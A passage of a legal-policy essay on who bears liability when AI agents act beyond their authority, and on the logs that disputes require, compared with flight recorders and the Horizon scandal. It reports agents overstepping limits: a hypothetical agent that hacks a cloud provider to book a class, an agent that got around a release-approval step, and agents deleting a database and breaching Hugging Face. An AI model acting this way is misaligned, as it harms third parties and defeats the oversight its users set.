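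The number of disputes could also become a problem. Mastercard and the research firm Datos Insights forecast that chargebacks will cost $46.1 billion worldwide in 2029, up from $36.9 billion in 2026. According to TechRound, the Consumer Bankers Association has warned that agents could overwhelm dispute systems by repeating mistakes such as duplicate orders. An agent that misreads "weekly" in an instruction could generate hundreds of claims before anyone corrects it, and a bank would have to process each one separately.

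The card network's decision on a chargeback binds the banks, but a merchant that loses can still sue the customer for the price, and a cardholder can sue her issuer under the Truth in Lending Act. Goodwin adds that following the network's rules will probably protect an agent's provider from the network's fines but not from its users' claims for breach of contract. Hardly anyone will sue over $180, so most chargeback results, including wrong ones, will stand.

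Larger purchases may well reach a court. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a flight within all of the user's stated limits but leaves only an hour to change planes, clear customs and check the bags in again. The mandate matches the ticket, and the airline sold what the agent ordered. No dispute code covers whether the user's permission was limited to tickets a traveller could use, which is a question of implied authority.

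## Liability law in the EU and the US, and the records it requires

The buyer who relied on the office agent's price offer has no card network and would have to use general liability law. Legislators in the EU and the US have been changing parts of that law to deal with AI. Some of the new rules require companies to keep records, while others let claimants see records or penalise companies that withhold them.

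### What the EU AI Act makes companies log

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places most of its duties on *high-risk* systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. RGPD's *Article 12* reproduces the three purposes of these logs. They must help people notice when the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights or has been substantially modified, help the *provider* (the company that supplies the system) monitor it after sale, and help the *deployer* (the business that uses it) monitor its operation.

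The Act specifies what logs must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that recognises faces in a crowd. According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.12*, those logs must include the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems have to work out for themselves which events to log.

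Article 12 has no general requirement to record who gave an instruction, what permission the system relied on or whether anyone approved the action. Suppose a recruitment agent rejects forty applicants because a manager from another department told it to. A log of inputs, outputs, times and model versions would show the rejections, but it might not show that the manager had no authority over the vacancy. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that such logs do not satisfy the Act when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks, because many serious failures come from confused roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. That is a reasonable reading of the article's purposes, but a provider could answer that the text never mentions delegation.

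The high-risk list is also narrow. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as scoring exams, sorting CVs, assessing borrowers and assisting in surgery. An agent that sends price offers, writes code or buys shoes would not normally be on the list, so Article 12 would not apply to most of the authority calls discussed so far.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, though other laws may require longer. Six months is short for a legal dispute. The tribunal ruled on Jake Moffatt's claim about fifteen months after he bought his tickets, and Anthropic took seven months to find the earliest of its four test incidents. A company that kept its logs for only the minimum period could lawfully delete them before a victim knew that anything had happened.

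These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed on 8 July, amended the Act to postpone them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the start date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms the first date, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* attributes both to Article 113 of the Act. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

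### How a claimant can demand the records

The AI Act lets authorities fine companies, but victims must seek compensation under other laws, such as the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which expressly treats software as a product. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes that the directive applies to AI systems placed on the EU market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Products sold earlier remain under the 1985 directive.

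The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Suppose a family uses an agent to tidy its home computer, and the agent deletes ten years of photographs. The family says it asked the agent to remove only duplicates. Under Article 9, if the family presents enough facts and evidence to make its claim plausible, the court can order the agent's supplier to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the supplier to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, which is useful when a log is thousands of pages long.

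Under Article 10, the court must presume that the product was defective if the supplier does not disclose the evidence. It must also do so if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The Directive's introduction gives the example of a product without the means to log its operation as the law requires, so a provider that ignores Article 12 of the AI Act may find it harder to defend a later claim for damages.

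Another presumption helps claimants who would find it excessively difficult to prove their case because the technology is complex. If the family can show that a defect was likely, the court can presume there was one, and it can do the same for causation. The supplier can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by producing an instruction from the family to delete the whole folder. The court would then have to decide what the family had permitted, which is the same question of interpretation that arises in agency law.

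The photographs qualify because the Directive covers the destruction of data not used for professional purposes. It also covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property, except property used only for work. But only natural persons can claim, and a purely financial loss is not enough. None of the earlier disputes would qualify, because PocketOS and Hugging Face are companies, the machine-parts buyer suffered a business loss, and the woman with the $180 shoes lost only money.

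The AI Liability Directive, a second proposal that the Commission made in September 2022, would have gone further. It covered fault-based claims, and companies could also have sued for financial losses if national law allowed it. A court could have ordered disclosure of evidence about a high-risk system and, if the defendant refused, presumed that the defendant had breached the relevant duty of care. In some cases the court could also have presumed that the fault caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year. The buyer therefore depends on national law, and countries differ in how much evidence one side must disclose to the other. Even the withdrawn proposal would probably not have forced disclosure of the office agent's logs, since its disclosure rule covered only high-risk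 systems.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

American law has no general equivalent of the EU's logging duty. California's AB 316, signed on 13 October 2025 according to Forkast, instead bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that defendants can still present evidence about causation, what they could have foreseen and other parties' share of the fault.

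Suppose a Californian car rental company sued the maker of Cursor over the PocketOS outage. Under AB 316, Cursor's maker could not escape liability by arguing that the agent chose to delete the database on its own. But it could point out that PocketOS had left a powerful token in an ordinary file, and that Railway's system carried out the deletion immediately. These arguments need evidence of what the token allowed, what the agent had read and how the request reached Railway. AB 316 doesn't require anyone to keep that evidence, but makes it more valuable by ruling out the autonomy defense.

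Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract is not invalid merely because software made it, as long as the software's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Baker McKenzie notes that this leaves the courts to decide when an action is attributable. So the office agent's price offer could bind the machine-parts firm, but the statute doesn't determine whether it does.

### Bills before Congress

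On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and they did not put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop them.

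The bill addresses a gap that the *Amazon v. Perplexity* ruling illustrates. The hacking statute applies to people, and a company whose agent breaks into a system may not have known about the break-in. Under the bill, a court would ask whether the company had been reckless or lacked safeguards, without needing to find that anyone intended the break-in. In a case like the Hugging Face intrusion, the internal alarms of May and June would be important evidence of what OpenAI knew. They would matter more than the agents' reasoning traces because the bill focuses on the company's state of mind.

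Congress had not passed the bill by 9 November, when the law firm Dickinson Wright discussed it in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Its prospects are uncertain. Krishnan reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (2026) that President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation and that the White House prefers voluntary commitments it calls "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal objected that a company could stop feeling bound.

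Two other proposals deal with records more directly. Senator Mark Warner's similarly named AI AGENT Act, introduced on 21 July, would require auditable records in real time, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Goodman (2026), a law professor, discusses an earlier draft that defined an agent's authority as express, documented, limited in scope and revocable. That would be a large change from agency law, under which much authority is implied. The office agent's instruction to help with correspondence is express and documented, but its supposed permission to send prices is neither. Under such a definition, a court could often decide whether an agent had authority by looking for the document.

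The other is a House bill from Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that it would give NIST, the US standards institute, a year to write standards for identifying agents and the people behind them. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them. Such standards would help an outsider find out whom to sue, but not what the agent's principal had allowed.

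Courts may examine OpenAI's conduct before Congress acts. Hugging Face decided not to sue, but Dickinson Wright describes two lawsuits by others. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, sued OpenAI under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants a court to stop the company from developing new models without safeguards approved by an outside party. OpenAI is contesting the non-profit's suit, citing its published technical report among other things. If either case reaches discovery, the claimants could ask for records not covered by METR's agreed questions.

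### Contracts that pass responsibility to the customer

While legislators consider making AI companies pay, some of those companies are changing their contracts to shift responsibility to customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest agent builders has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. PromptArmor, a security vendor, says the software company Splunk's terms make customers primarily responsible for reviewing and approving what Splunk's agents do. Splunk appears to accept liability for defects in its AI features and for gross negligence, but customers who fail to apply the required oversight may have to cover claims against Splunk.

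*Agents Aren't Agents* predicted that providers would use customers' approvals to make a harmful result look like the customer's own decision. Terms like Splunk's come close to that. Under such terms, a record that a manager clicked "approve" at 10:02 may help the firm show that it supervised its agent, but may also help the supplier show that the firm accepted the risk.

These terms bind only the parties to the contract. If the machine-parts firm accepted them, it may not be able to recover its loss from the agent's supplier. The buyer never agreed to them and can still sue either company. In the EU, a contract can't remove an injured person's rights under the Product Liability Directive. Some jurisdictions, including Singapore, also limit disclaimers in certain contracts.

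Contracts can divide risk more fairly when both sides have bargaining power. IMDA gives the example of a company whose agents buy goods throughout the week, while its staff review the purchases only at the end of the week. The company could negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within a week, so that staff could act on what they found in the purchase log.

### An agent that hacked a server to book a class

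IMDA's paper shows that much can remain in dispute even when the reasoning trace is available. It summarises discussions in which more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community worked through a hypothetical case. The participants included employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta, who did not speak for their employers.

Alice uses a personal assistant agent supplied by Company Y. She tells it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. Her instructions require it to ask before taking any high-impact action or opening sensitive data that she hasn't authorised. She has authorised it to use a document containing her personal and card details, stored with a cloud provider, Z. At midnight Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks Z's servers to reach the document. The attack prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' files, and some of those customers become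 victims of identity theft.

In its trace, the agent recognised the hack as a high-impact action on which it would normally have consulted Alice. It went ahead without asking because it thought she was asleep and the class might fill up. The agent clearly lacked authority, because Alice had told it to ask and no reasonable reader of her instructions would have thought they allowed a cyberattack.

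Alice's lack of permission doesn't determine who must compensate Z and its customers. Alice, Y, the model developer, the supplier of the browser-control tool and even Z all had some control over the outcome.

| Party | Reason to hold it responsible | Its likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | It could have trained the model to follow instructions more reliably and disclosed known gaps | It could not foresee how others would use the model |
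| Tool supplier | It might have blocked dangerous browser actions | The tool worked correctly |
| Company Y | It designed the agent and should have tested whether it obeyed users | It warned users that agents may act unexpectedly |
| Alice | She set the task and could have watched the agent | She told it to ask first, and constant watching would defeat its purpose |
| Z | It might have guarded against agents specifically | It took the usual security measures |

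To win a negligence claim, Z would have to show that a party owed it a duty of care, breached that duty and so caused a reasonably foreseeable kind of loss. Each step is difficult. Y had no direct relationship with the strangers whose files leaked, and a court may hesitate to make it liable to everyone. Nobody has settled how many safeguards are reasonable for a general-purpose agent. Foreseeability usually depends on the type of harm, not exactly how it happened, so a company that runs a trading agent can foresee financial loss without foreseeing theft. But a break-in is very different from booking a class, so the harm it causes may be harder to foresee. Some members replied that everyone knows agents behave unpredictably, so those who build and use them accept that risk.

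The trace helps with one part of causation. If it is accurate, better wording from Alice would probably not have prevented the hack, because the agent understood her instruction and disregarded it. IMDA warns that the trace may not be faithful. Even an accurate trace would not show whether the fault lay in the model's training, Y's design or both. Establishing that would require training records, test results and code that Alice and Z's customers do not have. In The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, the technology chief of GovTech Singapore, a government agency, says that sometimes nobody can establish the cause.

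The group also considered that the hack might have happened even though everyone took reasonable care. A negligence claim would then fail and the victims would bear their losses. *Strict liability*, which doesn't depend on fault, would avoid this. One version would make a single company compensate the victims and then recover shares from the others. Supporters thought this would spare victims a long technical argument. Critics feared that companies would face unlimited claims and that careful developers would pay as much as careless ones. The members did not choose between the two approaches, although most thought existing common law could handle many cases.

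One member described a real incident with the same authority problem. An agent had fixed a bug and needed the head of engineering's approval to release the fix, but he was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a way around the approval step. In both cases, the agent treated being unable to reach someone as a reason to proceed. A firm can log that mistake in detail, but it would do better to tell its agents beforehand to treat a lack of response as a refusal.

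### Why a firm might keep fewer records

IMDA's group suggested that presumptions or record-keeping duties could help claimants who lack evidence, and called for further study. The effect on companies is hard to predict, because a log can help or hurt a firm's case in court. *Agents Aren't Agents* warned that firms afraid of liability may discard their logs. Data protection law gives them a justification for doing so, since it generally requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need.

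A simple model shows when a firm gains from keeping logs. Let *L* be the average loss at stake in a dispute, *p* the share of disputes in which a complete log would prove the claimant right, *q* the claimant's chance of winning without a log, and *c* the cost of logging per dispute. A firm that cares only about these costs keeps logs if:

p × L + c < q × L

If *L* is $10,000, *c* is $500 and *p* is 30 per cent (all invented figures), a firm with logs expects to pay $3,500 per dispute. If claimants without evidence win only 10 per cent of the time, a firm without logs expects to pay $1,000, so it is better off keeping none. If a court presumes against firms with missing records and claimants win 80 per cent of the time, that rises to $8,000, and the firm has a strong reason to keep logs.

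On the same figures, a presumption would not persuade the firms with the worst agents, which have the most to hide, to keep logs. A firm whose agent is at fault in 90 per cent of disputes would pay $9,500 with logs and $8,000 without. Only a direct duty to log, with its own penalty, would give such firms a reason to do so. The model leaves out other uses of logs, as real firms also keep them to find faults, satisfy insurers and claim money back from suppliers. No study has yet measured how companies have responded to the new laws.

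The Product Liability Directive puts only part of the necessary pressure on suppliers to keep records. Its disclosure rule covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a supplier that never recorded the agent's instructions does not break the rule by failing to produce them. The family with the deleted photographs would then need one of the other presumptions. The presumption for missing logging functions applies only if another law required those functions, and the AI Act does not require them for most agents.

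Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure leaves a similar gap in American federal courts. It applies when a party loses electronic information that it should have preserved because it expected or faced a lawsuit. If the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the information and it can't be replaced, the judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. To presume that the information was unfavourable to the party that lost it, the judge must find that the party meant to deprive its opponent of it. The rule doesn't punish a firm for never having made a record, or for deleting one on a routine schedule before a lawsuit was foreseeable.

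Liability based on knowledge can also discourage firms from looking for problems. If a company is liable only for dangers it knew about, each internal report of a misbehaving agent adds to its legal risk. The "had reason to know" standard in the Hawley and Murphy bill reduces this problem, because a developer that ignored obvious warnings could be liable too. Legislators could go further by having courts and regulators reduce penalties somewhat for firms that investigate and report promptly.

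All of these laws treat logs as evidence, not as a replacement for a court. The AI Act's logs help companies and authorities monitor a system, while a judge applies the Directive's presumptions and hears the defendant's attempt to rebut them. The rule on withheld evidence comes closest to the card networks' system, because a missing record can determine whether a product is found defective. Even then, the claimant must prove her damage, and a court must order the company to pay.

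## Flight recorders and the Post Office Horizon records

A company that expects opponents to use its logs in court has a reason to keep poor ones. Commercial aviation has reduced this problem by making recorders compulsory and keeping the accident investigator's conclusions out of damages suits. The British Post Office had plenty of records, and it used figures from Horizon, its branch accounting system, to prosecute hundreds of branch operators who could not check them. Horizon had serious faults, but they explain only part of the difference between the two cases.

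### What flight recorders capture

A large airliner carries two recorders in crash-resistant cases. The *flight data recorder* is an action log. It stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed, engine power and the positions of the controls, and keeps at least the last 25 hours. US rules require 88 kinds of measurement on airliners built since August 2002. The *cockpit voice recorder* stores the crew's conversation, radio calls and background noise. It is the closest thing aviation has to a reasoning trace, since pilots tell each other what they are doing and often why, though they don't mention everything that influences them.

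Flight recorders can miss important evidence. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. The voice recorder kept only two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off in time after the landing, so it recorded over the emergency. Later that year Congress ordered a move to 25-hour recorders. Investigators also found that someone at Boeing's factory had opened the panel and not put back the bolts that held it. They found that Boeing had no record of this work, and nothing on board the aircraft could have supplied one.

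### An investigator who does not assign blame

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation, sets the rules for investigating accidents. It states that an investigation's sole objective is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the operator's country, may each send a representative. The investigating authority must be independent and have unrestricted access to the wreckage and recorders. It should publish a final report, within a year if possible.

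Investigators convert the recorder's raw values into speeds, angles and forces, and synchronize them with the voice recording and radar. They then test possible explanations against the wreckage and in simulators. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does this work. It is separate from the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The NTSB can only recommend changes, but the government must answer its recommendations within 90 days.

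The NTSB also relies on companies that could lose a great deal from its findings. It lets the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union join an investigation as *parties* because they know the equipment. It excludes lawyers and insurers, and it writes the analysis itself. *Safety in the Skies*, a 1999 RAND study of the NTSB, warned that parties who expect lawsuits have conflicts of interest and recommended that the board use more outside experts.

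Section 1154(b) of Title 49 of the US Code bars the use of any part of the NTSB's report on an accident as evidence in a suit for damages arising from it. Without the ban, jurors might defer to the government's opinion on the cause instead of deciding it themselves, and companies and crews would have more reason to guard what they tell investigators. NTSB regulations treat the investigators' factual reports separately, and lawyers may use those, including the recorder data. A judge can also order disclosure of the voice recording, under restrictions, if a fair trial requires it. The two sides then hire their own experts to argue about the cause.

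### USAir Flight 427

On 8 September 1994 a USAir Boeing 737 approaching Pittsburgh flew into another airliner's turbulent wake, rolled left and dived into the ground, killing all 132 people on board. Its data recorder stored only 13 measurements, which did not include the position of the rudder, the hinged surface on the tail that swings the nose left or right. Investigators had to calculate which rudder movements would have produced the recorded changes in heading, and listen to the pilots' breathing and grunts for signs of how hard they were pushing on the controls.

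Two other flights helped. A United Airlines 737 had crashed at Colorado Springs in 1991, but its recorder stored only five measurements and the NTSB had been unable to find the cause. In June 1996 the crew of an Eastwind Airlines 737 regained control after a similar roll and could describe what they had felt. Engineers then chilled a rudder control valve and pumped hot hydraulic fluid into it. The valve jammed, and further analysis showed that such a jam could move the rudder opposite to the pilot's command.

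The NTSB concluded in March 1999 that this was the most likely explanation for Flight 427. Boeing had argued that a pilot's mistaken push on the pedal also fitted the evidence. The record did not include the rudder's position, so the NTSB's conclusion was an inference, though well supported. The NTSB later revised its finding on the 1991 crash to match.

In 1997, after the crash, the FAA required airliners to record many more measurements, including the positions of the controls, so that future investigators would have less to infer. In 2002 it ordered airlines to fit a redesigned rudder control system to every 737 within six years. That deadline fell 14 years after the crash, so this way of learning can be slower than a lawsuit.

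The NTSB's work did not compensate the families, who made their claims against USAir and Boeing through the courts and mostly settled, without using the NTSB's conclusions as evidence. On international flights, the Montreal Convention of 1999 simplifies claims against the airline by requiring it to pay proven damages for a passenger's death or injury up to about $200,000, even if it did nothing wrong. The airline can avoid paying more only by showing that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely to blame. The convention also requires airlines to carry insurance. The NTSB therefore performs two of a court's functions, finding facts and publishing reasons that guide others, and leaves liability and compensation to a separate system.

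### How Horizon's figures became debts

Self-employed *subpostmasters* run most British post offices under contract. From 1999 they used Horizon, a computer system that Fujitsu supplied and maintained for the Post Office. Horizon recorded each sale and payment and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. If the subpostmaster counted less, the system showed a shortfall, and the Post Office demanded that the subpostmaster pay the difference.

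Horizon had no button for disputing a figure. At the end of an accounting period, a subpostmaster had to make good the shortfall or accept it as a debt before the branch could move on to the next period. Some emptied their savings to cover shortfalls. To keep the branch open, others signed accounts they knew were wrong, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting. The system therefore recorded subpostmasters as agreeing to figures they did not accept.

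The Post Office investigated these cases and brought most of the prosecutions itself, using the right of private prosecution in English law. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* counts more than 700 wrongful convictions. The Law Gazette counts more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015, including cases brought by other prosecutors. The Department for Work and Pensions also prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefit fraud with the Post Office's support, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

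### The presumption that the computer was right

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly before using its output as evidence. The Post Office complained that prosecutions could fail on this technical requirement. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section, and Parliament did so with effect from 2000. Courts now presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't.

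The lawyer Paul Marshall, whose criticism Solicitors Journal summarises, attributes the change to the false assumptions that a computer's user can usually see its errors and that most errors come from what the user typed. Subpostmasters could not see Horizon's worst faults at the counter. They saw a number that was too high and could not find out why.

The presumption is *rebuttable*, meaning that contrary evidence can defeat it, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held that evidence. Fujitsu archived the detailed audit data, and its contract limited how many extracts the Post Office could get without paying more. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, it found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof. The Post Office had treated a shortfall shown by an unreliable system as a certain loss and left the accused to show that no money was missing.

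### Known bugs and remote access

Seema Misra ran a post office in West Byfleet, Surrey, and went on trial in October 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000. Her defence blamed Horizon. Three days before the trial began, the Post Office's criminal lawyers received a report of a bug that had caused wrong balances at about 60 other branches. Post Office and Fujitsu staff had warned, in notes of a meeting, that news of the bug could affect cases in which branches disputed Horizon's data. The defence did not learn of the bug. The jury convicted Misra, who was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. Her conviction was among the 39 that the court quashed in 2021. *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (Fraser, 2019), which was attached to the judgment against the Post Office, lists the same bug first, under the name "receipts and payments mismatch".

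Fujitsu's engineers could also change branch accounts from their own offices. On the original version of Horizon, they could insert a transaction that looked as if the subpostmaster had made it. Delegation tokens for AI agents are meant to prevent this kind of confusion about who acted. In 2015 the Post Office still publicly denied that anyone could alter a branch's records remotely, although the accounting firm Deloitte had told it in 2014 that Fujitsu could.

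The Post Office hired a forensic accounting firm, Second Sight, as outside investigators. It dismissed the firm in 2015, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*, and later spent more than £100 million of public money fighting subpostmasters in court. Second Sight depended for its access on the organisation it was investigating, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI.

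### The Horizon Issues judgment

Alan Bates and 554 other subpostmasters sued the Post Office as a group. In March 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled largely in their favour on what their contracts meant. A second trial examined Horizon. In his judgment of 16 December 2019, he found that the original system, in use until 2010, was not remotely robust, and that its replacement was better but still had a significant number of bugs. He also found that bugs had caused false shortfalls on many occasions, and that Fujitsu could alter branch data without the subpostmaster's knowledge.

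The court reached these findings by hearing rival experts and making Fujitsu's engineers answer questions about internal records of known errors. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, gave evidence about remote access that other witnesses first disputed and then partly conceded. *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*, by four barristers (Green, Donnelly and colleagues, 2020), concludes from the judgment that parties need a realistic case and carefully prepared witnesses. For audit designers, it matters more that Horizon's logs became useful evidence against Horizon only once the claimants could compare them with the engineers' own error reports.

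The court established the facts, but repairing the harm at this scale took Parliament and public money. The parties had settled for £57.75 million days before the court issued its findings, and after legal costs and the litigation funders' share, the claimants received only about £12 million, or roughly £20,000 each. The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024 later quashed most of the remaining convictions at once, and government schemes have paid over £1 billion in compensation.

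### Why the presumption still stands

In January 2025, the government asked for evidence on the presumption that computers work correctly. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* argued that any change would need care, because computer records appear in so many prosecutions and proving that every device worked could slow them down. It suggested that text messages might need different treatment from figures calculated by software. It also blamed the Horizon convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and noted that no rule about computers stops a party from misleading a court.

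That last argument is partly right, since the Post Office hid what it knew. But the presumption made hiding it easier, because prosecutors did not have to prove anything about Horizon until a defendant had found a reason to doubt it. Restoring section 69 would not be enough, because in 1993 the House of Lords allowed a store detective who knew how the tills worked to vouch for them, and a Post Office manager might have done the same for Horizon.

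In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment that would have abolished the presumption. Courts would have had to be satisfied that computer evidence was reliable before admitting it, unless it was unchallenged or could not reasonably be challenged. Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Lord Arbuthnot saying that France, Germany and India apply stricter rules and that their criminal courts still function. He believed that the minister preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment, and the Victims and Courts Act received royal assent on 29 April, according to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Act 2026*.

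The rules have not yet changed in this respect. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), mostly in force since 5 October, changed some arrangements for helping witnesses to give evidence but left the parts on expert and hearsay evidence unchanged. The minutes of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's June meeting, *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026), list no discussion of computer evidence. They record that members agreed procedural rules cannot determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. If the same reasoning applies to the presumption, which is also common law, new rules could not abolish it, though they might improve disclosure.

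The Post Office has also kept its old habit. According to Hansard, Lord Beamish said in the same Lords debate that it was opposing the first appeal over Capture, an accounting program that some branches used before Horizon.

### Four differences

| | Flight recorders | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes and holds the record? | Equipment on the aircraft writes it; the investigator takes it after an accident | Fujitsu's software wrote it, and Fujitsu's staff could add to it; Fujitsu and the Post Office held it |
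| Who may challenge it? | The airline, manufacturer, union and other countries' investigators can dispute how the investigator reads it | A subpostmaster could object but could not inspect the system |
| Does the investigator have a stake? | The NTSB neither pays nor collects damages, though its parties may | The Post Office claimed the money, investigated the loss and prosecuted |
| Is learning separate from blame? | The report stays out of damages suits | A shortfall led to a demand or a charge, and admitting a bug endangered earlier convictions |

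Fujitsu, a separate company, kept the Horizon records, but this did little to protect the subpostmasters. An auditor using Zhao's loose standard of independence might have accepted Fujitsu as an outside record-keeper, even though its contract and reputation depended on Horizon. Fujitsu's archive used digital seals to reveal tampering, but these could not show that a transaction was correct when it arrived or that the subpostmaster had made it.

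Investigation without blame works in aviation partly because injured people can seek redress elsewhere. The subpostmasters already owed money or faced prison, and a confidential report recommending better software would not have helped them. They needed a way to force their opponents to answer. Britain later held a public inquiry, which could compel witnesses but by law could not decide civil or criminal liability. It also could not compel witnesses abroad. Jane MacLeod, the Post Office's former chief lawyer, lives in Australia and refused to give oral evidence.

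The same danger exists inside a firm that uses an AI agent. Suppose the firm whose agent emailed a document to a newspaper disciplines Alvarez because the chat window logged a confirmation under Alvarez's account. Alvarez denies clicking. The log belongs to the firm or its supplier, and both would prefer a human error to a software fault. If a court presumes that the software worked, Alvarez has to find the fault without access to the system. Baroness Kidron raised the same problem with the minister in March, about anyone accused because of a computer error.

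### Flight recorders and investigators for AI

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder to store what they sensed, what they did and information about their decisions. Ben Shneiderman argued in 2016 for an independent National Algorithms Safety Board to investigate serious failures. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) is more relevant to authority calls. It asks developers to keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used, and to share them with investigators. The investigators would look for causes in the system's design, in what the agent encountered, such as hidden instructions, and in the agent's own errors, such as misreading a request.

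In 2022 the United States set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, a kind of NTSB for software, in which officials and industry experts studied major security failures. Its 2024 report on an intrusion into Microsoft's email service found that the company could have prevented it and gave detailed recommendations. But the board could not compel evidence, and some members worked for competitors of the companies under review. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. An AI board set up the same way could be shut down just as easily.

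Critics of the analogy also point out that aviation has few accidents, standard equipment and a strong regulator. Airlines had seven fatal accidents in about 40 million flights in 2024, according to their trade association, IATA, and investigators can spend years on each. An AI agent doing office work may make several doubtful authority calls in a morning, and most of them may go unnoticed.

Aviation also has ways of learning from small mistakes. Many airlines analyse recorder data from ordinary flights for problems such as landing too fast, and the FAA generally agrees not to use the results to punish them. Pilots can also report their own errors to a confidential system run by NASA. If the error was inadvertent and they report it within ten days, the FAA usually waives the penalty. AI companies could copy both practices for agents' ordinary mistakes about their authority and keep full investigations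 for serious harm.

The objection about equipment is partly right. Thousands of 737s shared one valve design, so a single repair made them all safer. Millions of users may likewise share one version of a model, but each firm gives its agent different instructions, tools and permissions, and these often determine whether an action was allowed. Developers also replace models within months, so an inquiry as long as the one into Flight 427 would end long after the model it examined had gone out of service. Its lessons about permissions and confirmation steps would stay useful for longer.

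I think the lack of a strong regulator is the hardest obstacle. Airlines replaced the rudder because the FAA could order all of them to do it. The NTSB's finding alone could not have forced them to, and the United States has no AI regulator with comparable power.

Horizon has also led to proposals about how courts should treat software evidence. *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing from the law reform charity JUSTICE, argues that AI and deepfakes make tests of reliability more important. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, published by Bentham's Gaze, notes that the presumption also matters in payment disputes, where a customer may have to challenge a bank's record of what she approved.

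Marshall and eight colleagues propose a workable compromise in *Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence* (2021). A party relying on a computer record would first disclose the system's known errors, its security arrangements and any audits. The party would have to prove the system reliable only if that material cast doubt on the record. Under this procedure, Alvarez could ask for the supplier's list of known faults in the confirmation window, and for the names of everyone able to write to the log, before having to explain a recorded click that may not have happened.
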